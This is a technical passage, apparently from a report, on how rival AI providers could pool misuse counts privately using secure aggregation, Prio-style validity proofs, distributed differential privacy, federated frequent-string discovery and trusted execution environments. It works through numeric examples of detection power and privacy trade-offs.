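| Total | 1,760 | 0 | 21,760, which wraps to 1,760 |

The number a provider sends is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, whatever its count is. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the numbers sent look completely random, except that they have the right sum. An operator who adds them learns the total, 1,760, and nothing more about the individual counts.

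Each pair of providers can generate its masks from a shared secret instead of sending them to each other. Each provider publishes a public key, and any two can derive the same secret by combining one's private key with the other's public key. A random-number generator then turns that secret into as many masks as they need, so the pool could total thousands of counts at once. In a test with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers from each, Bonawitz and colleagues measured under a second of computing per participant and about two seconds for the server, so computing power would not be an obstacle for four companies.

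### When a provider drops out

Suppose D agrees on its masks and then fails before it sends its number. The other three numbers add up to 466 after wrapping, which is meaningless because the masks that A, B and C share with D are still in the sum. Those masks total 9,145. Subtracting them and wrapping again gives 1,321, the correct total for A, B and C, but the operator needs D's secrets to calculate the masks.

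In case a provider drops out, every provider splits its private key into shares at the start and gives one to each member. With a threshold of three, the provider draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and each member receives one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two points are compatible with every possible key. If D disappears, A, B and C can combine their shares to recover D's key and recalculate its masks.

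This recovery creates a new risk if D was only slow. Once the operator has D's masks, it can calculate D's count of 439 if the number 1,294 arrives late. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) that this can happen even if the operator follows every rule. A dishonest operator could also pretend that D had dropped out.

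Each provider therefore adds one more mask of its own and shares that out too. If D's number has arrived, the other members help the operator remove D's own mask. If it has not, they help the operator remove the masks D shares with them. They never do both for the same provider. In the version that guards against a dishonest operator, the members also sign the list of who has responded, so the operator cannot give them different lists.

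For four members, the formulas in the 2017 paper give a threshold of three. The pool could then still get a total if one member dropped out, but not if two did. The same threshold prevents an operator working with one member from unmasking another member's count.

Recovery from dropouts is slow in large groups. In the 500-participant test, the server's time rose from two seconds to 143 when 30% of participants dropped out, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck. Four companies could avoid recovery by abandoning a failed round and starting again with fresh masks.

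### Splitting each count between servers

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) needs no agreements between pairs of participants. Each participant splits its number into random shares and sends one to each of a few servers. With two servers and totals that wrap around at 10,000, provider A could split a count of 431 into shares of 6,120 and 4,311. The shares add up to 10,431, which wraps to 431, but either share alone is a random number.

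| Provider | Count | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 431 | 6,120 | 4,311 |
| B | 452 | 2,915 | 7,537 |
| C | 438 | 9,034 | 1,404 |
| D | 439 | 4,477 | 5,962 |
| Total after wrapping | 1,760 | 2,546 | 9,214 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals, 2,546 and 9,214, add up to 11,760, which is 1,760 modulo 10,000. A provider that drops out before sending its shares leaves no uncancelled masks, so the servers can add up the other providers' shares.

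In exchange, the providers have to trust the servers not to collude, because two servers that compared their shares could read every count. Prio protects the counts as long as at least one server is honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a hypothetical scenario in which a group of organisations uses it to compute a statistic over all their customers. If each of the four providers ran one server, each would need to trust only its own. But all four servers would have to stay online and behave correctly, because a single missing or false result makes the total useless.

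The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising this approach. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how participants and servers exchange messages. The latest version, the twentieth, dates from 21 October and is still a working-group draft that needs further revision. A separate draft covers the underlying cryptography.

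The protocol uses exactly two servers, a leader and a helper. The leader receives all the encrypted shares and forwards the helper's shares, which it cannot read. The draft warns against letting both servers depend on one supplier, such as a cloud company that stores both sets of shares unencrypted. AI providers would have to be careful here, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large cloud companies as well as members of the Frontier Model Forum.

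A pool of four would also fail to meet the protocol's basic assumption of a large number of participants, which Geoghegan and colleagues write is necessary for reasonable privacy.

### What four members can work out

Both methods are designed so that nobody learns more than the total reveals. A total from thousands of phones reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a total from four providers reveals more, because each provider can subtract its own count. Provider A, for example, learns that the other three counted 1,329 accounts between them.

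A learns little about any one rival from that alone. If A already knew each rival's average, the standard deviation of its estimate of one rival's count would fall from 20 to about 16. If A and B shared their counts, they would know that C and D had 877 between them, and the standard deviation for each would fall to about 14. If A, B and C all shared theirs, they would know D's count exactly. No cryptographic method can prevent this, because the providers need only subtract their own counts from the published total.

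Real providers also differ in size. If one of them had most of the accounts, the total would be close to its own count. If the pool counted misuse of a feature that only one member sells, the total would be exactly that member's count.

An attacker can also learn a member's count by comparing totals. Suppose the pool publishes 1,321 while D is offline and corrects it to 1,760 the next day. The difference, 439, is D's count. An attacker could arrange this by forcing D offline, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call an intersection attack. The IETF draft guards against this by releasing the total for each batch of data only once and refusing late contributions. It also sets a minimum batch size. A pool could copy these rules by publishing one total a week, never correcting it, and publishing nothing if a member is missing. The last rule would let any member block an alarm by withholding its count.

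### Adding the noise only once

Secure aggregation hides each provider's count, but the exact total can still expose individual accounts, so the providers may want to use differential privacy as well. The noise is too small to matter for one question at ε = 1. If the providers ask twenty questions a week and split a privacy budget of 1 equally among the questions, each question gets ε = 0.05, and the Laplace noise on each total has a standard deviation of about 28 accounts. If each provider added that much noise to its own count, the standard deviation for the total would be about 57.

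Under secure aggregation, the operator sees only the sum of the providers' counts, so each provider can add a fraction of the required noise and the fractions combine in the sum, as the survey *Improving Utility of Differentially Private Mechanisms through Cryptography-based Technologies* (2020) explains. If the operator could read the individual counts, each provider would need to add the full amount.

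*DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) applied the idea to electricity meters. Each of n participants draws two random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/n and scale 1/ε, and adds the difference between them to its figure. The n differences sum to noise with exactly the Laplace distribution that a trusted party would have used. In the four-provider example, the noise each provider adds has a standard deviation of 14.

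Modular arithmetic needs whole numbers, so the noise must be in whole numbers too. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, built a system that uses a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. It essentially matched the accuracy of adding noise centrally, using fewer than 16 bits per value.

With the alarm set at 3 standard deviations above normal, detection power is near 60% if the noise is added once and about 25% if all four providers add it separately. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, so the pool would have false alarms in more than 0.2% of weeks at that level. Raising the alarm level to bring this down to the bell-curve rate of 0.13% reduces detection power to 52% and 17%, respectively.

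Even the 52% figure holds only if the person reading the total is an outsider. A member can subtract the noise it added, which leaves less noise than ε = 0.05 requires. To protect accounts from members as well, the remaining providers must add enough noise without counting any that an attacker knows.

| Providers whose noise an attacker may know | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of detecting the campaign in a week |
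|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 52% |
| One | 33 | 44% |
| Two | 40 | 33% |
| Three | 57 | 17% |

The false-alarm rate is fixed at 0.13% in every row. Protecting against three colluding members requires as much noise as when each member adds noise separately, because the fourth member must then add the full amount alone. Joint noise helps most if the members are mainly worried about outsiders or about a single member acting alone.

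The servers could add the noise instead. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a simple approach in which both servers add noise independently, so one dishonest server cannot remove the protection. If each adds the full amount, the total noise has a standard deviation of 40 and the chance of detection is 33%.

### Questions that a sum can answer

The providers must agree in advance on what to count, and each must apply the same definition to its own log. If one provider's detector flags an activity that another's does not, the total combines counts of different things, and nobody can tell this from the total alone. Patterns that no one has thought to define are not counted.

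Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh show how to encode data so that averages, variances, counts by category and simple regressions can be computed from sums. Their method can also reveal whether any participant answered yes, without showing which ones or how many. It is impractical for some statistics, such as an exact median over a wide range of values, which needs very long encodings.

If each provider submits its count and the square of its count, the pool can use the two totals to calculate the variance, a useful measure of how much the counts differ. In the example, the standard deviation is under 8, so the rise is spread evenly. The standard deviation would be 69 if all 160 extra accounts were at one provider and the others were at their normal level.

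But every extra total gives members more information for working out each other's counts. If A and B colluded, they could subtract their own figures from the total of the counts and the total of the squares, and learn that the other two counts add up to 877 and their squares to 384,565. Only 438 and 439 fit, so A and B would know both remaining counts, although not which belonged to whom.

The largest practical drawback is that nobody can break down the total by provider after an alarm. A result of 1,760 could come from a campaign spread over all four services, a faulty detector at one of them or a news story that changed what people asked. Each provider would have to search its own log, where the count may look only slightly high. The members could agree to reveal their counts after every alarm, but that would give rivals the figures that secure aggregation was meant to hide.

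### False counts and what validity proofs catch

Because the providers can't see each other's counts, they can't easily tell when one of them lies. Suppose D doesn't want an alarm, perhaps because it would have to explain why its service attracts misuse. It reports 398 instead of 439. The total becomes 1,719, one short of the alarm level, and the other three think the week's total was high but tolerable. Only D, which can add back the missing 41, knows that the true total was 1,760.

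Masking does not stop a provider from submitting false counts. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what participants submit, and that a participant who doubled its real values might be hard to spot. They considered having each participant prove that its number lies in an allowed range, but with the techniques available at the time, one such proof would have required more resources than the rest of the protocol.

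Prio's main advance was to make these proofs cheap. Suppose the pool allows counts from 0 to 511, the range of nine binary digits. D's true count of 439 is 110110111 in binary. D splits the count and each of its digits into shares for the servers. It must then prove two things without revealing any digit:

- each digit b is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0;
- the digits add up to the count when weighted by 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1.

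The first condition takes nine multiplications, one for each digit. D fits one polynomial, f, through the left-hand inputs of those multiplications and another, g, through the right-hand inputs. D then multiplies f by g to get a third polynomial, h, and sends shares of h to the servers. The servers, which can build their own shares of f and g, pick a random point r and check whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If D has cheated on any multiplication, f × g and h are different polynomials and can agree at only a few points, and D cannot predict whether r will be one of them.

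If the check uses M multiplications, a cheat escapes detection with probability at most (2M + 1) divided by the modulus, which must be prime. For nine multiplications and a modulus near 10,000, that is about 0.2%. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh mostly used an 87-bit modulus, which makes the probability negligible. Their five-server test system ran 5.7 times slower than one with no privacy protection, which would hardly matter for four weekly counts.

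The proof would stop D from submitting 5,000, or a negative number disguised by the wrapping, but not 398, which is an ordinary count. Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish a valid measurement from a correct one, and their protocol checks only validity.

This may be good enough in a phone survey, where each participant contributes 0 or 1 and a lie changes the total by one. But each provider in the pool contributes a count in the hundreds, and a lie of 41 was enough to keep the alarm from going off. A narrower range would not help much, because it would have to include 398. An upper limit of 511 is already too low for a campaign concentrated at one provider, which would raise that provider's count to about 560.

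The providers could submit a separate 0 or 1 for every account, so that the proof covered each one. But D would still write its own 10 million reports and could change 41 of them. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating participants to keep out fake ones, but in this pool D itself would vouch for its accounts.

The servers can also falsify the total, since both Prio and the IETF protocol guarantee a correct result only if every server is honest. That is a reason not to let members run the servers, although members would then have to trust outsiders with the shares. To catch a false count that passes the proof, someone would have to compare it with the provider's log. An independent auditor could do that for a sample of weeks, but would then see the private data the pool was meant to protect.

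### Whether hidden figures satisfy competition law

Competition law is one of the main reasons for AI providers to hide their figures from each other, because the 2014 American guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not cover business details. Secure aggregation hides each firm's figures from the operator, and from its rivals unless enough of them collude. This removes the most obvious way a pool could expose business details.

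It is not settled whether secure aggregation is enough, because a total can be commercially sensitive even if every figure behind it stays secret. For example, the pool might add up its members' active accounts to turn its counts into rates. Each member could then divide its own number by the total and learn its exact share of the group's business. A regulator might object to this even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

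The number of members matters too. Until they withdrew the guidance in 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five organisations contributed to each statistic and none supplied more than a quarter of it. A pool of four providers sharing weekly counts would have failed the conditions on age and number of contributors. The guidance never covered counts of misuse, which are further removed from prices. But it suggests that regulators may care whether a total is broad enough to hide individual contributions, as well as whether the inputs stayed secret.

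Competition law could also add to the cryptographic protection by giving providers a reason not to collude. Three providers that combined their counts to expose the fourth's would have to show each other their own figures, which might itself breach that law. However, one provider could still pass its count to another without anyone noticing.

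## Federated analytics for finding unexpected patterns

Secure aggregation misses any kind of misuse that the providers have not agreed to count. Federated analytics, which also leaves the data with its holders, covers a wider range of questions, including which activities are common enough to report. Google and Apple developed many of its methods to learn new words from phone keyboards without reading what people typed, but applying them to the logs of rival AI providers is still only a proposal.

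### The query cycle

*Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) introduced the term with an example from Google's Pixel phones, which recognise nearby music by comparing it with a database stored on the phone. Google's engineers wanted to know which songs the phones recognised most often, without learning what had played near any one phone.

The server sends the same query to several hundred phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone computes its answer from its own history, and secure aggregation gives the server only the totals. Google's first improvements to the song databases raised song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones. Ramage and Mazzocchi mention noise as an extra protection. A pool that promised differential privacy would have to add noise before releasing the totals.

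AI providers could follow the same steps. They would agree on a question, each run the same program on their own logs, combine the partial results and release a noisy answer. They could then use that answer to choose the next question, and so work towards a pattern they had not anticipated.

### From millions of phones to four companies

Hospitals and banks can use these methods too, according to a survey also called *Federated Analytics* (2023), but most practical experience comes from phones. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) is an interview study of federated learning, a related technique that trains a model on data that stays with its holders. It notes that the best-known working systems connect large numbers of devices, and that networks of organisations have received less attention.

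The privacy guarantee for individual accounts still holds when companies pool their logs, because hiding one account in a total takes the same amount of noise whether 40 million accounts are stored on 40 million phones or in four companies' logs. The companies themselves don't get the protection that each phone had, because a total from only four providers does little to hide each one's figures.

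Some of the limits on phones don't apply to companies. A phone may go offline and can send only short messages, so keyboard systems collect very little from each one. A provider can search its complete log in a data centre as often as the privacy budget allows.

However, coordinating organisations is harder than coordinating devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that one or a few organisations usually run a system of devices, while a network of organisations has to reconcile different systems or agree on standard formats. Organisations may also hold different information about the same people. If an actor takes one step of a task at each provider, adding up the providers' counts will not reveal the task, because no provider can count the combination of steps.

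### Growing a tree of frequent strings

A keyboard maker looking for new words cannot set up a counter for every possible string, because 100 possible characters give 10^20 strings of ten characters. *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that builds words one character at a time instead. If many people type a word, at least as many type its first letter and its first two letters, so the server can drop any beginning that few people share.

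In the paper's example, 20 people have one word each. Four have "sun", four have "moon", three have "star", and the other nine each have a different word. In each round, the server picks ten people at random and shows them the beginnings that have survived so far. If a person's word starts with one of these beginnings, that person votes for the beginning plus the next letter of their word. Beginnings with at least two votes survive.

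| Round | Surviving beginnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | s, m |
| 2 | st, su, mo |
| 3 | sta, sun, moo |
| 4 | sun (complete), moon |
| 5 | moon (complete) |
| 6 | none, so the search ends |

"Star" drops out in the fourth round because the server happened to pick fewer than two of the three people who had it.

The random selection and the minimum number of votes provide the privacy, and the method adds no noise. One person's word can change the result only if the server picks that person and the extra vote lifts a beginning to the minimum. If the server picks m of n people in each round, requires θ votes and allows words of up to L characters, the guarantee simplifies to

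ε = L · ln(1 / (1 − θm/n)), with δ = (θ − 2) / ((θ − 3) · θ!)

The example with 20 people is too small for the guarantee to apply.

In the four-provider example, this method would almost certainly miss the campaign. With strings of up to ten characters, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8, the pool would have to set a threshold of 12 votes and could pick only about 317,000 of the 40 million accounts in each round. If the campaign's 160 accounts all used the same unusual string, an average of only 1.3 of them would vote per round. About 2,700 accounts would have to use a string that shared no beginning with others for the method to have a 90% chance of finding it.

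A dishonest provider could also choose its own sample so that it supplied 11 of the 12 votes. If the string then survived, the provider would know that at least one account elsewhere had it.

Because providers can search their complete logs, they could let every account vote in every round and add Laplace noise to the totals. If each account votes for one string and the pool divides ε = 1 equally among ten rounds, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of 14. If a string needs a noisy total of at least 100 to pass each round, a string used by 160 accounts passes all ten about 99% of the time. However, the noise can also produce strings that no account used, because about 23 in a million counters with no votes would pass 100 by chance.

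Common strings could still use up most of the votes. In the Apple study *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics*, Chadha, Chen and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by giving phones a list of known words to skip. A second run with such a list found more words, even though the two runs had to share one privacy budget. A pool could similarly exclude activities it already monitors.

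### How much the searches find

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on words from Twitter that were missing from a large dictionary. The method found 65% of the 50 most common words at ε = 1 and 76% at ε = 4, and reported no false ones. A method modelled on Apple's, in which each phone adds its own noise, found 17% to 25% at ε = 1. The researchers had to guess some of Apple's settings, so Apple's real system may perform differently.

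Google later used a version of the tree on its Gboard keyboard, with each phone also randomising its votes. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an initial test on rare words that Google already knew. The words it found covered 77.1% of the uses of words on the test list. This rose to 83.1% when each phone chose at random which of its words to vote for, instead of favouring its most frequent ones. Splitting the same 15 million users between two runs, with the second skipping words the first had found, raised it to 92.1%.

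In the live search for unlisted English words, also with 15 million users, coverage was only 16.8%. The words found included "dragonborn", "srry" and some Spanish words. Many of the missed words were probably names, typing errors and other rare words that a private method should hide. Even so, the trial on known words greatly overestimated live coverage, and organisations that tested a pooled search on campaigns they had already caught could be misled in the same way.

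Noise can also add false words to the results. In Chadha and colleagues' tests on comments from 1.6 million Reddit users at ε = 1, between 33% and 46% of the reported words were words no participant had submitted. The researchers had allowed up to half of the reported words to be false because a stricter limit also removes real ones.

Patterns are also harder to find in small populations. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Gboard's tree search took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. Google's newer system, which runs inside secure hardware, found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

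### A threshold for categories nobody listed

The newer system counts every word that turns up, adds noise to each count and publishes the words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold, rather than growing a tree. Researchers call this private partition selection. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the aim as releasing as many real items as possible while protecting everything one user contributed. According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), Korolova and colleagues first proposed the basic method in 2009 for publishing search queries.

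Adding noise to the counts would not be enough to protect people here, because a label can itself expose someone. If one account's conversations produced a label that combined a person's name with an illness, publishing it would reveal that private information whatever the count.

The threshold therefore has to be high enough that a label from a single account almost never appears. Such a label has a true count of 1. With Laplace noise, the chance that its noisy count exceeds a threshold ρ is ½ · e^(−ε(ρ − 1)). Setting this chance equal to δ gives

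ρ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

*Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this rule for users who contribute several items. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8, the threshold is about 19 accounts, and a stricter δ of 10^-10 raises it only to about 23. If the campaign's 160 accounts all do something new, and it gets a label that no other account has, that label is almost certain to appear.

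The threshold rises much faster if an account can carry several labels, because each count then gets only a share of the privacy budget (ε and δ).

| Labels allowed per account | Threshold | Chance that the pool publishes the campaign's label (160 accounts) | Chance that one provider's own list includes it (40 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 98 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
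| 8 | 159 | 53% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 415 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With one label per account, the providers could publish separate lists and compare them, because 40 accounts are enough to clear the threshold. With twenty labels per account, the campaign goes undetected even in the pooled data. Pooling therefore helps detect the campaign only when the number of labels per account is between these two.

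A better rule would not improve the last row much. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (2026) credits Desfontaines and colleagues with the best possible rule for one item per user. If that rule were applied to each label with a twentieth of the budget, a label would still need about 355 accounts, instead of 415, to have an even chance of appearing.

Gopi and colleagues reduce the loss by changing how accounts contribute. Each account has a total weight of 1 to divide among its labels. If every account divided its weight equally among twenty labels, the campaign's label would receive a total weight of 8, well below a threshold of about 21. In their method, accounts contribute one after another, and none adds weight to a label that has already reached a cutoff somewhat above the threshold. Common labels reach the cutoff early, so if the campaign's accounts otherwise have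 only common labels, nearly all of them can put their whole weight on the campaign's label, which then very probably appears in the results. However, the method requires someone to keep the running totals, and that party sees every rare label before the threshold removes it.

Protecting people with accounts at several providers also raises the threshold. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) defines a single privacy guarantee for all of a person's records across organisations. If each person can have one account with one label at each of the four providers, the threshold at ε = 1 rises from 19 to about 77, but the campaign would still appear.

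The percentages in the table do not measure detection power, because the threshold does not filter out harmless labels. A new film or a popular homework question would also appear on the list, and someone would have to recognise the campaign among them.

### Giving the same activity the same label

These calculations assume that all four providers give the campaign the same label. If each used its own wording, the pool would receive four labels with 40 accounts each. With five labels per account, the threshold is 98 accounts, so a shared label with 160 accounts would clear it but the four separate labels would not.

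Studies of how people use AI suggest that providers are far from sharing a vocabulary. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all drew on O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic had Claude place about 1 million conversations in a hierarchy of tasks that its own researchers had built. Microsoft had GPT-4o match 200,000 Copilot conversations to broader work activities. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to classify about 1 million ChatGPT conversations, then reported the results in still broader groups and in 24 categories of its own. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes other researchers who start from what a user wants, such as guidance or information, and adapt categories made for web searches.

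Providers can adopt similar categories when they want to. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, used categories close enough to those of an earlier ChatGPT study to compare the two products. It found that ChatGPT users leaned more towards creative thinking and interpreting information. However, such categories are too broad to reveal a campaign of 160 accounts.

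Shared category names are not enough if the classifiers apply them differently. In the original count, with its normal total of 1,600, the increase shrinks from 160 to 80, or 2 standard deviations, if the classifiers at two providers put the campaign's conversations in some other category. Detection power then drops from 84% to 16%, no better than one provider working alone. The total can also rise by 160 without any campaign if one provider updates its classifier and the new version wrongly flags 16 more accounts in every million.

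The providers could reduce these errors by all running the same version of one open-weight classifier and testing it on the same examples. They could also group activities without naming them. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) looks for frequent items among groups of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. If every provider used the same embedding model and the same numbered groups, they could use the group numbers as shared labels for activities that nobody had named.

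### When the providers' users differ

Even if every organisation applied labels in the same way, their logs would still show real differences in use. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through the routing service OpenRouter by model developer. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use, while use of Google's models was more varied. For OpenAI's models, science fell from more than half of the text processed early in 2025 to under 15% late in the year. Analysts who saw such a drop in one member's figures could not assume that people had lost interest in science, because a few large customers might have changed models.

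Differences of this kind can hide a shared pattern if each provider reports only its own most common labels. Suppose each of the four providers lists its top ten new labels, and each has ten labels that appear at no other provider, with 60 accounts per label. The campaign, with 40 accounts at each provider, is on none of the lists, although its total of 160 is the highest of any label.

*Federated Heavy Hitter Analytics with Local Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Ye and Hu, 2024) measured this problem with two to eight parties whose data differed. In its method, each party builds the first few levels of the tree from its own users' data. The parties then combine their counts and extend the beginnings that are most common overall. After that, each party uses the previous party's results to discard unpromising candidates. The method randomises every user's answer before counting it, which adds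 more noise than AI providers would need.

With four parties and ε = 4, the method reached an F1 score of 0.80 for the ten most common words. On artificial data from eight parties it scored 0.63, or 0.54 when the researchers made the parties less alike. Merging the parties' separate lists scored 0.50 and 0.40, respectively. Even with the better method, a party's own list contained on average only 18% to 41% of the true top ten, depending on the dataset.

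People who switch providers can create a false pattern. If provider A's classifier flags 60 ordinary accounts in every million and provider B's flags 20, four million people moving from B to A would raise the total number of flagged accounts by 160, even if nobody changed their behaviour. Economists have found a related problem. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the estimated effect of AI on employment depends on which company's usage data the researchers use, and it shrinks when they reweight the data.

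Each provider could compare its counts with its own earlier counts before sending anything, which would remove steady differences between classifiers. This would not help when customers switch providers or one classifier changes. To recognise those cases, analysts would need to know which provider's count had risen and how its customer base had changed. Secure aggregation hides each provider's count, and rivals would be reluctant to share changes in their customer base.

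## Analysing joined logs inside secure hardware

A program that could read all four providers' complete logs would avoid many of these problems. If customers moved from provider B to provider A, the program could find the same people in both logs, so their move would not look like a rise in misuse. No provider would give its logs to a rival, but a provider might send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Google already uses TEEs to study how people use AI on its phones. No group of AI providers has announced a shared version, so the idea that rivals could use one is an inference from Google's system.

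### From encrypted upload to restricted output

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common design in which the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key where no software can reach it. The operator can still switch the machine off, but sees only encrypted data. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, so developers can run ordinary programs inside it.

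Encryption would not protect the data if the program inside the secure hardware sent it to the server's owner. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program the chip has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The outsider can then compare the signed hash with that of the published program. In Meta's analytics system, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), each phone makes this check before it sends any data.

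Google's system, confidential federated analytics, adds a key management service that itself runs in a TEE. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the sequence:

1. A phone fetches an encryption key from the service and checks that the service is running the published software.
2. The phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and their privacy settings.
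3. The service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the policy.
4. The program inside analyses the data and adds noise. The result can leave in readable form only after the service has recorded its release.

The phone uploads data only if both the service's software and the access policy appear in a public transparency log. Without that log, an operator could show auditors one policy and give selected phones another.

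The record of releases also protects the privacy budget. Without it, an operator could run the same count 100 times and average the answers, cutting the noise from 1.4 accounts to 0.14. The service stores the record with the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record would also lose access to the data.

### Google's analysis of Recorder transcripts

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarises speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learned what people use the app for without reading their recordings.

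The system takes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Their phones encrypt and upload the transcripts. Inside AMD SEV-SNP hardware, Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with about four billion parameters, sorts each transcript by topic. The model processes one upload at a time, and the software resets the model's state after each one so that nothing carries over.

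The program then counts the topics, adds noise and releases a histogram with a user-level ε of 1. A slide by Tandon in the June 2026 talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* illustrates the result with invented topics. "Reminder" and "Business Meeting" are common enough to appear, but "Alien encounter" is not.

The user-level guarantee depends on how often each phone uploads. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats every upload as a separate unit, so a phone that contributed several uploads to one histogram would have weaker protection than ε = 1. They planned to let the program regroup uploads by user inside the hardware.

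The program must also cap how many topics one upload can count towards, and it sets the cap near the 83rd percentile of topics per upload. Cheu and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit an exact percentile. Suppose the attacker adds 99 fake uploads to Alice's, 82 with one topic each and 17 with two. The 83rd of the 100 values is then always Alice's, so the cap reveals whether she had one topic or two. Google therefore makes this step differentially private too. This attack would be easier in a pool, where each member supplies a large part of the data.

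In 2026 Google extended the approach to arbitrary Python programs. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model for the Gboard keyboard. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new version performed as well as the existing model on measures such as typing speed, with a privacy budget a third as large. The newer system matters for a pool because joining records requires a more general program than sorting uploads one by one.

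### Why the prompt can change

Google's developers can give Gemma a new question without phones having to accept a new access policy, because the policy specifies the program that caps, counts and adds noise, but not the prompt.

Suppose a developer asks whether a transcript mentions a particular person's insurance claim, and Gemma outputs "yes" for a single upload. That raises the count by one, and the noise at ε = 1 is large enough to hide a change of one. If Gemma output the person's name as a new topic, that label would almost never pass the threshold for release, because it came from only one upload. The guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, because the noise is scaled to the largest change one upload can make.

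The cap on each person's influence works only if the model processes each person's data separately. If one prompt covered two people's transcripts, the first person's words could alter the answer counted for the second. A second question about the same data uses more of the privacy budget. An example policy in Cheu and colleagues' paper allows each upload to contribute to only one result, so a new question would need new uploads.

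A poor prompt can still produce a misleading histogram. The guarantee concerns privacy, and Gemma may misclassify as many transcripts as before.

### What a shared version would add

In a pool, the four providers would take the place of the phones. Each would encrypt its log entries under an access policy that all four had approved, and a program inside the TEE would join the entries. Recorder's users chose to take part, but a provider already holds its customers' conversations and could add them all to the pool without asking the customers.

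The program could run one classifier over every log, so disagreements between providers' classifiers would no longer reduce the pool's detection power. It could also account for each provider's size and customer turnover without revealing those figures to rivals.

Comparing individual records would bring a larger gain. Suppose the campaign's 160 accounts belong to 40 people, each with one account at every provider. Suppose also that a shared detail, such as a payment card, links each person's accounts. In a normal week, an average of 25 people show the watched activity at all four providers, with a standard deviation of 5. The campaign raises that number by 40, or 8 standard deviations. Even with noise at ε = 1, the pool would detect the campaign more than 99% of the time.

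A careful actor would use different cards and addresses. If only ten of the 40 people left a link, the joined count would have about a 14% chance of detecting the actor, compared with 84% for the simple total of accounts. The program could match on the content of conversations instead, but innocent users also send similar requests.

Unlike separate counts, joined logs can also reveal a task that someone has split between providers, with one harmless-looking step at each. The program inside the TEE can compare full records, so the pool loses detection power mainly through restrictions on what may leave the TEE.

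### Noisy totals or named accounts

The pool could release only noisy totals, as Google does. Alternatively, it could release alerts that name accounts, with each provider seeing only its own accounts. A TEE can enforce either rule, because it runs whatever program the policy approves. Daly and colleagues make the program's author responsible for anonymising the results.

| Pattern | Chance that a noisy total at ε = 1 detects it | What named alerts would deliver |
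|---|---|---|
| 160 accounts with no links between them | 84% | 1,760 accounts, of which 1,600 are ordinary |
| 40 people linked across all four providers | over 99% | 260 accounts, of which 100 are ordinary |
| One person who takes one step of a task at each provider | 0.37% | That person's four accounts, if the program recognises the task |

The percentages assume a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, and the last also assumes that the combination of steps normally never occurs. The program may have identified that person with certainty, but the noise must still hide any single person. Providers also can't tell from a total which accounts to investigate.

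Named alerts solve both problems but give up differential privacy for everyone the program might name. Mistakes then affect particular people. If a rule wrongly flagged one account in 100,000, it would name 400 uninvolved accounts among the pool's 40 million every week. Even if it caught 144 of the campaign's 160 accounts, only about a quarter of its alerts would be right. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag at most one account in 2.5 million.

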